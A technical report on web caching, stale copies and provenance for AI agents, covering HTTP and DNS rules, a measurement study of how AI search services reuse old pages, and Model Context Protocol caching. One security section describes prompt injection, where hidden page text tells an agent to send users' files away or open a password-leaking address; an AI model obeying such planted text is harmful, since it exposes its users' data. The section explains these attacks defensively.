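The `max-age` value is a TTL in seconds, so a cache may reuse this page for an hour. Under the standard, a copy is "fresh" until its age reaches that limit and "stale" afterwards, whether or not the page has changed. The copy naming Adler is therefore still "fresh" at 12:30, although it is already wrong. To avoid confusion, this report uses "expired" for copies past their limit.

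Despite its name, the `no-cache` instruction lets caches store a page but requires them to revalidate it before every reuse. A server must send `no-store` to forbid storage. A shop with fast-changing prices might use `no-cache`, since its pages can be stored safely but may be out of date when reused. A bank would use `no-store` for an account statement.

Many pages arrive without an expiry time, and the standard then lets a cache estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. The register's page last changed 218 days earlier, so without `max-age` a cache could reuse it for almost 22 days. The estimate assumes that a page unchanged for months will probably stay unchanged for a few more weeks. That is reasonable for most pages, but this one changed within ten minutes. Cache operators often cap the estimate, commonly at one day when Cohen and Kaplan were writing. In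 their logs from 2000, 70% of requests were for pages that had a modification date but no explicit expiry time.

The program requesting a page can also state what it will accept. It can send `max-age=60` to ask for a copy no more than a minute old, or `no-cache` to ask the cache to check with the original server first. Sending `min-fresh=600` requests a copy that will stay within its limit for another ten minutes, which could suit an agent that expects to act on the page later. Caches may ignore any of these instructions, so sending one doesn't guarantee a recent copy.

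Revalidation uses the last two headers in the example. The ETag is an identifier that the server assigns to a version of the page. Once the copy has expired, the cache sends the ETag back and requests the page only if the current version's ETag is different. If the page is unchanged, the server replies with status code 304, "Not Modified", and no content, and the cache keeps its copy and counts its age from zero again. If the page has changed, the server sends the new version. A cache can do the same with the Last-Modified date, but the ETag is more reliable, partly because the date is only accurate to the second.

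A 304 reply shows that the page has not changed, but the page itself may be out of date. Monday's newspaper article, for example, would pass this check and still name Adler.

HTTP does very little to invalidate stored copies. When a request successfully changes a page, any cache it passed through must revalidate its copy before using it again, but HTTP doesn't notify other caches. If the clerk updates the register through the government's network, a cache in that network may drop the old page, but the search company's copy stays in use until it expires.

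### Reusing expired copies on purpose

An outdated page is sometimes better than none. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defines two instructions that a server can send to let caches use expired copies.

The first, `stale-while-revalidate`, avoids making users wait. With `max-age=600, stale-while-revalidate=30`, a cache reuses the page normally for ten minutes. If a request arrives in the next 30 seconds, the cache returns the expired copy at once and checks in the background for a new version to give later visitors. This hardly matters on a busy site, but an agent that requests a rarely visited page once may get the old version.

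The other instruction, `stale-if-error`, covers failures. With `max-age=600, stale-if-error=1200`, a cache that tries to revalidate after 900 seconds and receives a server error may return its old copy. After 1,800 seconds, it must pass on the error. Nottingham advises website operators to add the periods together and consider whether they can tolerate the total, since a page with `max-age` and `stale-while-revalidate` both set to 600 seconds could be 20 minutes old when a reader sees it.

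Nottingham intended expired copies to carry a warning header, but Fielding and colleagues removed that header from the HTTP standard because caches did not add it in practice. A program now has to infer that a copy has expired by comparing its age with its limit. Where an outdated copy could do harm, the server can send `must-revalidate`, which requires a cache to return an error if it cannot check an expired copy. Fielding and colleagues reserve it for cases such as a financial transaction that would otherwise silently fail.

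### Remembering that nothing was there

Caches also record that something does not exist, which is called negative caching. The best-developed rules for this come from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. If many people mistype the same name, a DNS server can store the answer that the name does not exist instead of looking it up each time. The stored answer becomes wrong as soon as someone registers the name.

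A negative answer needs a TTL like any other, but there is no record to attach one to. Andrews (1998), in *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)*, solves this by having the authoritative server send the surrounding domain's administrative record, which includes a time limit for negative answers. Limits of one to three hours had worked well in practice, while limits of more than a day had caused problems. Each server also has to pass on the remaining time instead of restarting from the full amount. Otherwise, two misconfigured servers could keep passing the same "does not exist" answer back and forth, resetting its timer each time so that it never expired.

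A failed lookup is different from an answer that the name does not exist. Andrews allows servers to remember a failed lookup for at most five minutes, because the fault may end soon and does not show whether the name exists. Forgetting failures immediately is also harmful. During a Facebook outage, servers that could not find its addresses kept asking, and queries to the .com and .net servers rose from 7,000 to 900,000 a second, according to the IETF's *Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures*. Since 2023 the IETF has required DNS servers to remember failures for a short time.

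Agents also receive negative answers, such as "no retraction notice found". An agent that stores one needs to store its date with it, and should not record a search that ended in an error as one that found nothing.

### How long a copy is likely to stay right

The right TTL depends on how often the fact changes. The standard model assumes that changes happen at random moments, independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ. To find the chance that a fact survives for a time t, divide t into n short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about λt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches

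P(still right after time t) = e^(−λt)

A fact that changes once a day on average has a 96% chance of being the same after an hour and a 37% chance after 24 hours.

A cache that refetches the page at fixed intervals of length T uses each copy at every age from zero to T. Averaging e^(−λt) over that span gives the share of time the copy is right, and the rest is the share of time it is stale:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

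At one change a day, the copy is stale about 2% of the time with a one-hour TTL (λT = 1/24) and about 37% of the time with a 24-hour TTL (λT = 1).

| Average rate of change | TTL of 1 hour | TTL of 24 hours | TTL of 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 2% | 37% | 86% |
| Once a month | 0.07% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Once a year | 0.006% | 0.14% | 1% |

When λT is small, the stale share is roughly λT/2, so halving the TTL halves that share and doubles the number of fetches. If the cache waits for a request before it refetches an expired page, users get slightly fewer stale answers than the formula gives, because the first answer after each expiry is new.

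Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived these formulas for web crawlers, which face the same choice for millions of pages. (They use "age" to mean the time since a copy became outdated, unlike here.) To test the model, they downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. However, daily visits could not distinguish several changes in a day from one, and four months was too short to measure pages that rarely change.

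Their most surprising result is that a crawler that cannot keep up with every change keeps more of its collection current by visiting all pages equally often than by visiting each page in proportion to its rate of change. In one example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total. The best plan never visits the fastest-changing page, because a new copy would be out of date within hours, and divides the visits among the other four, whose copies stay current longer. For a collection of 100 million pages visited once a month on average, with change rates estimated from the 1999 data, proportional visits would keep 12% of copies current, equal visits 57% and the best plan 62%.

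This plan maximises the number of correct copies and treats every page as equally important. An agent that needs today's share price cannot skip it just because it changes too fast. But refreshing a fact that changes this quickly in advance is still mostly wasted work, so the agent should fetch it when the question comes up.

The constant-rate model poorly describes facts that change on a schedule. Suppose a railway changes its fares every year on 1 January. A price copied on 31 December is certain to be wrong a day later, but the model gives it a 99.7% chance of still being right because the average rate is one change a year. A price copied on 2 January stays correct for almost twelve months. For such facts, the date of the next change is far more useful than the average rate, and HTTP lets a server give an exact expiry date in the `Expires` header.

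Changes also come in bursts. Editors might change a page about a severe storm 100 times in one week and leave it alone for the rest of the year. A copy with a 24-hour TTL would be stale about 93% of the time during that week and never afterwards, but the formula, using the yearly average, predicts 13%. Most people will probably consult the page during that week, so the average understates how often readers get a stale copy. A recent change often makes another one soon more likely, but the model assumes that changes are independent.

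### How age adds up along a chain

The formulas assume that the cache fetches directly from the source. Often it copies from another cache, and then the ages add up. Suppose caches A, B and C each apply a one-hour TTL, counted from the moment they receive a page. A fetches the register at 11:50. B copies it from A at 12:49, C copies it from B at 13:48, and an agent receives it from C at 14:47. No cache exceeded its TTL, but the copy is almost three hours old and still names Adler. For a fact that changes once a day on average, the chance that the copy is outdated rises from 4% after one hour to 12% after three.

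HTTP prevents this if each cache passes on the copy's age. The `Age` header gives the estimated number of seconds since the original server produced or last confirmed the page, including time spent in every cache along the way. At 12:49, A would send its copy with `Age: 3540`, so B could use it for only one more minute. By the time C asked at 13:48, both A's and B's copies would have expired, so the request would reach the register and C would receive Brandt's name.

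A cache calculates the age of a page in two ways and, to be safe, takes the larger result:

apparent age = max(0, time of reply − Date header)

corrected age = Age header + (time of reply − time of request)

current age = max(apparent age, corrected age) + time stored here

If B sends its request at 12:49:00 and gets the reply two seconds later, the apparent age is 3,542 seconds, counted from 11:50:00, and the corrected age is also 3,542 seconds (3,540 + 2). Thirty seconds later the current age is 3,572 seconds, and B may use the copy for another 28 seconds. If A had left out the `Age` header, the corrected age would be only two seconds, but the apparent age would still be right as long as the clocks agreed. The standard allows caches to skip the apparent age, but one that does depends entirely on other caches reporting correctly.

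Fastly, a company that runs caches for other websites, describes the same subtraction in its documentation page *Age*. A page that arrives with a 30-second limit and an age of 10 seconds can be used for 20 more seconds. In June 2024, Nakamura proposed adding the standard's calculation to the web server freenginx in the patch *Cache: added calculation of the Age header*. Fielding and colleagues warn that a missing `Age` header does not mean the page came straight from its source.

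Passing on a copy's age keeps caches within the time limit the source set, but it makes them less efficient. In Cohen and Kaplan's simulations, a cache that fetched pages from another cache could answer 20% to 25% fewer requests without checking than one that fetched from the original servers, because its copies arrived with part of their time already used up.

Information usually reaches an AI agent through stores that are not HTTP caches, such as a search index, a tool's own collection of pages or the agent's notes. The HTTP rules do not necessarily cover what an application does with a page after retrieving it. Chen and colleagues found that several AI search services largely ignore `Cache-Control`, though the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has its own TTL field. If a tool extracts a page's text and discards the headers, no later step can recover the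 `Age` or `Date`. The agent can then only calculate the page's greatest possible age by adding up the TTLs of all the stores it passed through, and if any of those TTLs is unknown, the agent cannot put a limit on the age.

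## How AI search services and tool protocols reuse old copies

HTTP lets a website state how long others may reuse its pages, but an AI search service can ignore this limit. In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how several services behave and found that they often kept copies past the limits websites had set. Developers who build agents on these services can sometimes see how old a copy is or ask for a new one. Some vendors deliberately offer stored copies because live pages carry security risks. Tool protocols and developers' own caches create more copies, each with its own expiry rule.

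### Measuring a cache from outside

Outsiders cannot see how a search service stores pages, so Chen and colleagues set up two websites and logged every request. One was behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites, with caching switched off. The other answered requests directly. Each test page contained unguessable codes, and each address contained a tag identifying the AI service under test, so the researchers could match every page request to a question.

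In a typical test, the researchers asked the service for one code on a new page, which made it fetch the page. They then waited, sometimes changing the page, before asking for a different code from the same page. If the service gave the right code without sending a new request, it must have kept a copy of the page, because the second code had not appeared in its first answer. If the page had changed, the code in the answer showed which version the service had used.

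The researchers ran these tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026, usually at least three times for each condition. They tested the developer APIs from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and ran smaller tests on consumer apps such as ChatGPT. They treated Google's API separately because its tool often failed to read their pages.

### A page fetched for one customer, reused for another

In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another, even when the two customers asked from different countries. They also reused a page when the same customer switched models. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between separate logins every time, and Grok did so in two of three runs. The Gemini app reused pages only within one login. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI downloaded the page again for each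 question.

The age of the page an agent receives can therefore depend on when someone else last requested it. An agent may call its tool now and still receive a copy retrieved yesterday morning.

Sharing also raises a privacy question, since some links lead to a page personalised for one recipient. Chen and colleagues tested such links through the APIs and found no leaks. The services either kept a separate copy for each full address or, in Anthropic's case, sometimes removed the personal part of the address before fetching.

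### Ignored instructions and missing checks

To see whether the services follow `Cache-Control`, the researchers served the same page under 19 header settings and asked the services about it at intervals that doubled from 2.5 to 80 minutes. Some settings forbade storage, some required a check before every reuse, and others allowed reuse for a minute or an hour.

OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes and then fetched it again, regardless of the header. xAI did not fetch any page a second time during the test, and Anthropic did not either until 15 October. From 17 October onwards, Anthropic fetched pages marked `no-store` again for every question about them, but it still reused pages marked `no-cache` and pages marked `private`, which means shared caches should not store them. Website owners who wanted current answers could therefore rely only on `no-store`, which worked with only one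 of the three vendors and only from the middle of the study. Chen and colleagues point out that vendors could follow existing instructions just by changing their policies.

None of the three API fetchers ever tried to revalidate a copy, and they downloaded the whole page whenever they returned to the website. A service that never revalidates cannot confirm that an old copy is still correct, so even an accurate copy was last checked when it was last downloaded.

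### How long an old version lasts

When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to show the new version after about 30 minutes. Anthropic and xAI still gave the old version a day or more later. The researchers also tested whether services keep a copy longer when it is used often, by asking about some pages several times and leaving others alone. Frequent use did not make OpenAI or xAI keep copies longer. The researchers could not run this test on Anthropic because it kept its copies of HTML test pages for more than three days.

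Results from two new websites might not apply to established ones, so the researchers also used eight public counters whose values only rise. These included the number of the latest item on the discussion site Hacker News and the length of the Ethereum blockchain. If a service returns a value that the counter passed eight hours ago, its answer is eight hours out of date. The researchers asked each service for each counter's value every 45 minutes for about three days and recorded the true values every five minutes.

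| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused pages across API customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No copy found to share |
| Time before an update could appear | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more | Not tested |
| Typical lag on public counters | About 1 hour | About 11 hours | About 8 hours | Near zero |
| Response to a repaired "not found" page | New fetch after about 25 minutes, but usually the old error in the answer | Still reported as broken after about 11 hours | No new fetch seen | Not tested |

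The counters' headers made no visible difference to the lag. Anthropic's figure is the time since it fetched its copy. The other figures are measured slightly differently, but this hardly matters for counters that change within minutes.

Some answers were much further out of date than usual. OpenAI repeated one value from crates.io, a registry of software packages, until it was about 40 hours behind. Anthropic answered most questions about a counter run by the US standards agency NIST from a copy more than ten days old, although the page is marked `no-store`. Chen and colleagues cannot explain why Anthropic followed that instruction on the researchers' own pages but not on NIST's.

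Google's answers were almost always current when its fetch succeeded. When the fetch failed, Google sometimes returned an outdated number, and its typical answer was then more than a day behind. On the researchers' own website, Google downloaded the page again each time they repeated a question, after 5 and 15 minutes. Google says its tool tries the web index first, but these pages were new and so probably not in it. An older page might well come from the index.

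The researchers also tested 90 busy homepages. Anthropic reported when it had retrieved each copy, so they could read the copy's age directly. Of Anthropic's answers, 65% came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. The researchers had asked about each page only 20 minutes earlier, so most of these copies must have existed before they started. For pages that set a limit on reuse, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from copies past that limit.

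The homepage test was inconclusive for the other services, because an answer that did not match the current page might have come from an old copy, or the model might have quoted the wrong lines or paraphrased. OpenAI gave ten answers that looked outdated, but there were also nine cases where an answer that should have been current did not match. Citations did not help, since xAI cited the page in nearly every answer but said in 46% of them that it could not read the page.

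### Old answers after a new fetch

In about 60% of follow-up questions in the update and error tests, OpenAI fetched the new version of a page but still answered from the old one. Anthropic never did this, and xAI did it in 2% of follow-ups in the error test.

The outdated answers took less time and used about a third fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and the vendor charges for) than the updated ones, as if the model had not read the new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool may answer from the copy it already holds and use the new download to update that copy for the next question. This would resemble the `stale-while-revalidate` instruction, except that the website never gave permission. This is a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI can see these steps, but it would also fit the lag of about an hour on the counters. The questions were 45 minutes apart,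 so an answer taken from the previous question's download would be at least 45 minutes old.

If the guess is right, asking a second time may give a better answer. Publishers also could not tell from their website's logs whether a correction had reached the person who asked. A publisher who corrects a price at 13:00 and sees OpenAI fetch the page at 14:00 might conclude that the 14:00 answer gave the new price, when the new price would first appear in the next answer.

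### Remembered errors

The services also cached failures. To test this, the researchers served an error during the first question, repaired the page and asked again. They used three errors: 503 (temporarily unavailable), 404 (not found) and 403 (access forbidden).

Anthropic's search service did not fetch the repaired page after any of the three errors (403, 404 or 503) during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting that the page was broken. OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes, then fetched the repaired page but still reported the original error in 70% of these trials. xAI's service detected the repair promptly after a 403 or 503, but not after a 404.

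Caching a 503 for hours is hard to justify, because the code means that the fault is temporary. DNS servers may cache a failed lookup for at most five minutes. Anthropic's fetcher also made only one attempt in nearly every case, so a fault lasting a few seconds could keep a page out of its answers for the rest of the day. An agent that receives such an error cannot tell whether the page is still down or the error is hours old.

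### Dates and corrections that never reach the model

Even a new copy of a page can lack the text that shows how old its content is. None of the three API services returned text that a page adds by running JavaScript or text stored inside a script block. About 40% of the homepages that Chen and colleagues checked contain JSON-LD, a machine-readable data format stored in script blocks. News sites often use it to give an article's publication and modification dates, so an agent may lose the source date unless the visible text repeats it. Similarly, if a shop loads its current prices with JavaScript, the fetched page may contain no price.

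xAI read only the first half megabyte of long pages without telling the user. A correction notice at the foot of such a page would not reach the model, though the website had sent it.

### What the study leaves open

The measurements show how old a reused copy can be, but not how often ordinary users receive one. A service can reuse only pages it already holds, and only the vendors know how often their customers ask about the same pages. The tests cost about $400 in API fees, which limited how many conditions the researchers could try. They also used cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini, though how pages are stored probably depends more on the search tool than on the model.

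The figures may also soon be out of date. Anthropic changed its handling of `no-store` within two days in October, during the study, and an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite found pages reused for only 10 to 15 minutes. The 30 minutes and the 11 hours are therefore evidence that long lags occur, but a developer should test the service before relying on any particular limit.

### What developers can see and set

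Of the APIs tested, only Anthropic's reported when it had fetched a page. Chen and colleagues found that its `retrieved_at` field matched their own records to within about a minute. The field gives the original download time even when the tool returns a stored copy, so an agent can calculate how long ago Anthropic fetched the page.

Anthropic's fetch tool returns the time a page was retrieved, while its separate search tool returns the date the site was last updated. The search tool's 2025 documentation calls this field `page_age`, although it contains a date rather than an age. Neither tool returns both the update date and the retrieval time, so an agent that needs both has to use both tools and match the results by URL.

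Developers can also request a new copy from Anthropic's fetch tool by setting `use_cache` to false. The setting is available in versions of the tool dated 9 March 2026 or later and defaults to true. Anthropic recommends turning the cache off only when the user explicitly asks for new content or the source changes quickly, because a live fetch takes longer. With the cache off, Chen and colleagues obtained a current version of the NIST page, which Anthropic had otherwise served from a ten-day-old copy. The developer chooses the setting in the tool's definition, before the model decides which pages to open. An application that handles both encyclopedia entries and share prices might therefore use two agents or two kinds of request, one with the cache and one without.

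A cruder way to get a new copy from services without such a setting is to add an extra item, such as `?x=1`, to the end of the address. All three API services treated the altered address as a new page and fetched it. Many websites ignore items they do not recognise and return the usual page. Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so an agent using it cannot invent such an address, and the developer or user would have to supply it. This method also loses any savings from the cache and gives the website an extra request to handle.

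OpenAI lets developers choose between live and stored content. In its Responses API, `external_web_access` is true by default, and setting it to false restricts the search tool to stored content. An older version of the tool, `web_search_preview`, ignores this setting and behaves as if it were true. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to its Agents API, describes the same choice as a mode that can be `live` (the default), `cached` or `disabled`.

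A search service with live access can still answer from a stored copy instead of downloading the page again. OpenAI's fetcher could reach the researchers' websites throughout the study, but OpenAI's answers came from stored copies for the first half hour. OpenAI's citations give a page's address, its title and the passage of the answer they support, but not the time of retrieval, so a developer cannot tell from them whether the model read a stored copy or a new download.

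The same setting can also mean different things on different platforms. AWS's *Web Search* describes the search tool in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service offering other companies' AI models. Bedrock uses OpenAI's setting name and its default of true so that developers can move an application across without changing the request. But Bedrock currently takes all its results from Amazon's own index and cache, even when the developer has permitted external access. If the account lacks permission for external access, the model answers from stored content and reports that it could not reach the external web.

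A developer who moves a program from OpenAI to Bedrock without changing it may switch from live search to a cached snapshot. If a page is missing from the cache, the model may tell the user so or answer from the best information it has. Bedrock's results contain a title, a URL and an extract, but no date for the copy.

### The security case for stored copies

A web page can contain instructions aimed at the agent that reads it, such as a hidden sentence telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. This is called prompt injection. An agent that can access private files or run programs can do serious damage if it obeys these instructions.

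By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex searches stored copies in an index maintained by OpenAI instead of fetching live pages. *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, says this "reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live content", though users should still treat the results as untrusted. Users can choose live search instead, and Codex switches to it by default when they give the agent full access to the computer. Unless the user changes that setting, the agent is therefore more exposed to hostile pages when it has the most power to act on them.

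Stored copies give an attacker less control over what the agent reads. The owner of a live website can recognise an AI fetcher and show it a different page from the one people see, or change the page minutes before an attack. An index fixes the text at the time of the crawl and gives the operator a chance to screen it. Searching only stored copies also prevents one kind of data leak, because a lookup in the operator's own index sends nothing to outside websites. On the live web, an attacker can trick an agent into opening an address that contains a password, which sends the password to the attacker's server. Anthropic restricts its fetch tool to known addresses to prevent such leaks, and AWS emphasises that requests stay within its own systems.

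The protection is partial because if an attacker planted the instruction before the crawl, the index contains it too, and may keep it after the website's owner has removed it from the site. OpenAI does not give a figure for how much the risk falls.

Outdated information can itself be a security problem. Suppose a programmer asks Codex whether a software library is safe to install, and the library's maintainers published a warning that morning. A copy stored the day before would not include the warning, and the agent might install the vulnerable version. Live search would have found the warning, but would also have exposed the agent to whatever else was on the web. The better choice depends on what the agent can do and how quickly the fact changes. An agent that reads public pages and can only write text risks little by using live search. If the agent can run commands, a developer could have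 a separate agent with no access to files do the live search and pass on only the version number or price it finds.

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, version 0.142 of Codex added an `indexed` mode that searches live but opens only pages that OpenAI's server has approved. Vaughan rates the risk of prompt injection as minimal for the cached mode and low for the `indexed` mode. However, OpenAI's security page lists only the cached, live and disabled modes.

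### Caching in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach databases, file stores and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server program offers tools and data, and a client in the agent's application requests them. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 added rules on how long a client may reuse what it receives.

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind these rules, explains that clients previously depended on server notifications to learn of changes. Notifications need a connection that stays open, which is hard for many clients and servers to support, and they don't show how stable the data are. McCaffrey decided against relying on HTTP headers because MCP also runs over connections that have none, such as a link between two programs on the same computer.

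Model Context Protocol's *Caching* requires the server to send two fields. The first, `ttlMs`, is a TTL in milliseconds. A client should treat the response as fresh while

current time < time of receipt + `ttlMs`

A value of zero means the response expires immediately, and clients should assume zero if an older server omits the field. As with `max-age` in HTTP, the value is only a hint. If a new request fails, the client may keep using the expired response.

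The other field, `cacheScope`, determines who may share a copy. With `public`, any client or gateway (an intermediary that passes requests from many clients to servers) may store the response and give it to any user. With `private`, a cache may reuse it only for requests made under the same authorisation. A server can still send a notification that immediately invalidates the copy before the TTL runs out.

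The rules cover six operations, but not the results of tool calls. Four of the operations list tools, prompts, resources and resource templates, one describes the server, and `resources/read` returns the content of a resource such as a file. Suppose the government of Adler and Brandt offers its register through MCP. If the register is a resource, each reading arrives with a TTL. If the server instead offers a tool called `get_minister`, the client receives a TTL for the tool's description but not for the name the tool returns. Agents get much of their changing information through tool calls, so the data that most needs a TTL may arrive without one. However, reusing tool results can be risky because some tools carry out actions. A client that reused an old response instead of making a new payment or booking would leave the action undone.

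The clock also starts when the client receives the response, and the rules include no counterpart to HTTP's `Age` header, so a gateway may make an old copy appear new. Suppose a gateway reads the register at 11:50 with a `ttlMs` of 3,600,000 (one hour). At 12:49 a client requests the same resource, and the gateway returns its copy, which has one minute left. If the gateway forwards the original `ttlMs`, the client will start a new hour and may use Adler's name until 13:49, almost two hours after the gateway read the register. Each further gateway could add up to another hour.

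This is an inference from the rules, not an observed fault. A gateway could avoid the problem by sending the remaining time, here 60,000 milliseconds, as DNS servers must do with their stored answers. The Model Context Protocol neither forbids nor requires this, so a client cannot know whether a gateway does it.

### Caches that agent builders add

Developers often add their own cache because tool calls take time and cost money. The simplest kind stores each result under the tool's name and exact arguments. If the agent calls the weather tool for Oslo twice in ten minutes, the cache returns the first result again. MCP supplies no TTL for these results, so the developer has to choose one, preferably for each tool separately. The cache can keep a unit converter's results indefinitely, but it may need to discard seat availability within seconds or not store it at all.

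An agent's own actions can also make a stored result outdated. If the agent books a seat, its stored list of free seats becomes wrong, however recent the list is. The cache can discard the list in response only if the developer has recorded which tools change the data that other tools read. The agent won't see a change made by someone else, such as another passenger's booking, until the TTL ends.

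Other caches match questions with similar meanings, so they can reuse an answer when a question is worded differently. A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If a new question's embedding is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer without calling the model or the tool. This works well for "What is the capital of Norway?" and "Which city is Norway's capital?"

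Matching questions by similarity works badly when they differ only in time. "Who is the transport minister?" and "Who was the transport minister on Monday?" have similar wording and may well have similar embeddings, but their answers differ once the minister changes at noon on Tuesday. Even an identical question can get a wrong answer, because the cache may return at 15:00 an answer it stored at 11:55 that Tuesday. Similarity shows whether two questions ask for the same thing but not whether the answer has changed, so the cache needs a separate expiry rule.

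According to Chen and colleagues, most retrieval systems search a fixed collection of documents, where such a rule matters less. Newer designs for the open web either reuse a stored answer or page only while it is likely to be current, or fetch pages again and update only the parts that changed. Reusing stored copies depends on a good estimate of how often the content changes.

Many systems store each page as short passages and retrieve only those relevant to a question, so one answer may combine passages from several websites, fetched at different times. HTTP treats a page as a single object, so a change to one sentence makes every passage from that page count as out of date, including those that are still correct. Chen and colleagues regard how to apply freshness rules to passages as an unsolved problem. A developer can at least store the page's address and retrieval time with each passage,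 so that the system can check the original page later.

All these caches add to the search service's own delay. Suppose an agent's developer sets a TTL of one hour, and the fetch tool returns a page that the vendor downloaded 11 hours ago. If the hour starts when the page arrives, the agent may use the page until it is 12 hours old, even though its records show nothing older than one hour. If the tool reports when the vendor downloaded the page, the developer can start the hour then, and the cache will reject the page on arrival. The developer then has to request a live copy, since an ordinary second call would probably return the same old copy.

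## What to record with each retrieved item

An agent can work out how old a fetched page is only if its software keeps the dates that arrive with the page. Those dates may be permanently lost once a program reduces the page to plain text or a model summarises it. The software should save a provenance record on retrieval, showing where the item came from, which copies it passed through, and when.

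### The fields

| Field | What to store | What it lets the agent do later |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The page's exact address, or the database query with its arguments | Fetch the same item again |
| Version identifier or content hash | The ETag or version number, or a code calculated from the text | See whether the item has changed |
| Source date | The date of publication or last change, and where that date came from | Put conflicting versions in order |
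| Retrieval time | When the copy in use left its origin | Limit how far the copy can lag behind the page |
| Verification time | The last confirmation against the authoritative source | Calculate the item's age |
| Effective period | The start and end of the fact's validity, if known | Answer questions about the past and notice that a fact has ended |
| Declared TTL | The limit the source set, and when it began to run | Decide whether to check before reuse |
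| Chain of sources | Every document and copy between the origin and the agent | Find the authoritative source and avoid counting one check twice |

A content hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing even one character gives a different code. Pages often change in trivial ways, such as when a site swaps an advertisement, so it is better to hash only the main text. A second hash, of the sentence that supports the claim, shows whether that sentence is still there after an edit elsewhere on the page.

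The software around the model should fill in most of the record, because it has the clock and the server's headers. A model might invent a time or copy a false one from the page. The model should fill in only the fields that require reading, such as which sources the page cites.

Here is a completed record for the newspaper article that named Adler, as the agent's software might store it at 15:00 on Tuesday:

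```
Item:               17
Claim:              Adler is transport minister
Address:            news.example/rail-fares
Content hash:       9f2c41d0 (main text)
Source date:        5 Oct 2026, 17:00 UTC (printed under the headline)
Retrieval time:     6 Oct 2026, 11:50 UTC (reported by the search tool)
Verification time:  unknown, probably no later than 5 Oct 2026, 17:00 UTC
Effective period:   unknown
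Declared TTL:       none passed on by the search tool
Chain of sources:   article > search index > agent
                    (the article gives no source for the name)
```

The software can calculate from this record that the name is probably at least 22 hours old. It is actually 23 hours old, but the article doesn't include the time the reporter consulted the register.

Several fields in the example are unknown, and the record should mark them as unknown instead of substituting another available date. If a tool does not report when it fetched a page, the software can store the time it received the result, but under a separate name. Otherwise a copy from last week would appear to be seconds old.

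### Standards that cover parts of the record

*PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general vocabulary for the chain of sources. It describes provenance in terms of entities (such as documents), activities (such as writing or crawling) and agents. In PROV, an agent is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, so the reporter, the search company and the AI system are all agents. In the example, the index copy derives from the article, which derives from the register.

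PROV also has more specific kinds of derivation. The documentation of prov, a software library for writing such records, lists revision, quotation and primary source. The distinction helps an agent check a claim. It can compare a quotation with the original word for word, or follow a link to a primary source to look up the fact itself.

Databases that keep histories can store a fact's effective period alongside the period during which the database listed it. The database language SQL has supported both since 2011. Suppose Adler took office on 2 March, and the clerk did not record Brandt's appointment until 14:00 on Tuesday. The register would then contain these rows:

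| Minister | In office from | In office until | Row recorded | Row replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 2 March | No end date | 2 March, 09:00 | 6 October, 14:00 |
| Adler | 2 March | 6 October, 12:00 | 6 October, 14:00 | Still current |
| Brandt | 6 October, 12:00 | No end date | 6 October, 14:00 | Still current |

If an agent gave Adler's name at 13:00, its developer can see from the rows that the answer was wrong even though the agent had read the register correctly.

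Few websites keep such a history, but web archives hold earlier versions of many pages. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) describes Memento, a protocol for finding them. A program sends the requested date in an `Accept-Datetime` header to a service called a TimeGate, which directs it to a saved version. That version comes with a `Memento-Datetime` header giving its date. A TimeMap lists all the versions a server has on record.

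The TimeGate returns the best match it has, perhaps the version nearest in time, so the agent should record the date it receives, not the one it requested. Sending `Memento-Datetime` also commits the server to keeping the saved content unchanged. If an archive saved the page, an agent that stores the version's address can later show exactly what it read.

For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, one published version of the protocol's schema allows an optional `lastModified` annotation on content, including content inside tool results. This partly makes up for the missing TTL on tool results, but the field is ambiguous. The schema defines it as the time of last modification, yet its examples include the time when someone attached the resource. A file written in 2019 and attached this morning could therefore carry this morning's date. A developer could also send the complete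 record in the schema's free-form `_meta` field, but other developers' programs would not know how to read it.

### How dates go wrong

The source date is the least reliable date in the record because it usually comes from the page. Many pages have no visible date, and some fetch tools discard the metadata where publishers put one. A crawler may then estimate the date from one that appears near the text or from the day it first found the page.

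An accurate date can also mislead. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, describe how website owners fix a typo or adjust the formatting to reset a page's "last updated" stamp, because search engines often rank pages higher when they look new. They cite earlier web studies that found most updates are minor. If the agent has an older record of the page, it can compare hashes of the main text. If the hashes match but the date is newer, the main text has not changed.

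Some publishers put new dates on old stories to attract clicks. An agent can't detect this from one copy of a page, but an archived copy may reveal it. If an archive saved the same text in 2019, the text can't date from 2026, even if the page has that date. Finding no archived copy doesn't show that the page's date is correct, since archives miss many pages.

### United Airlines, September 2008

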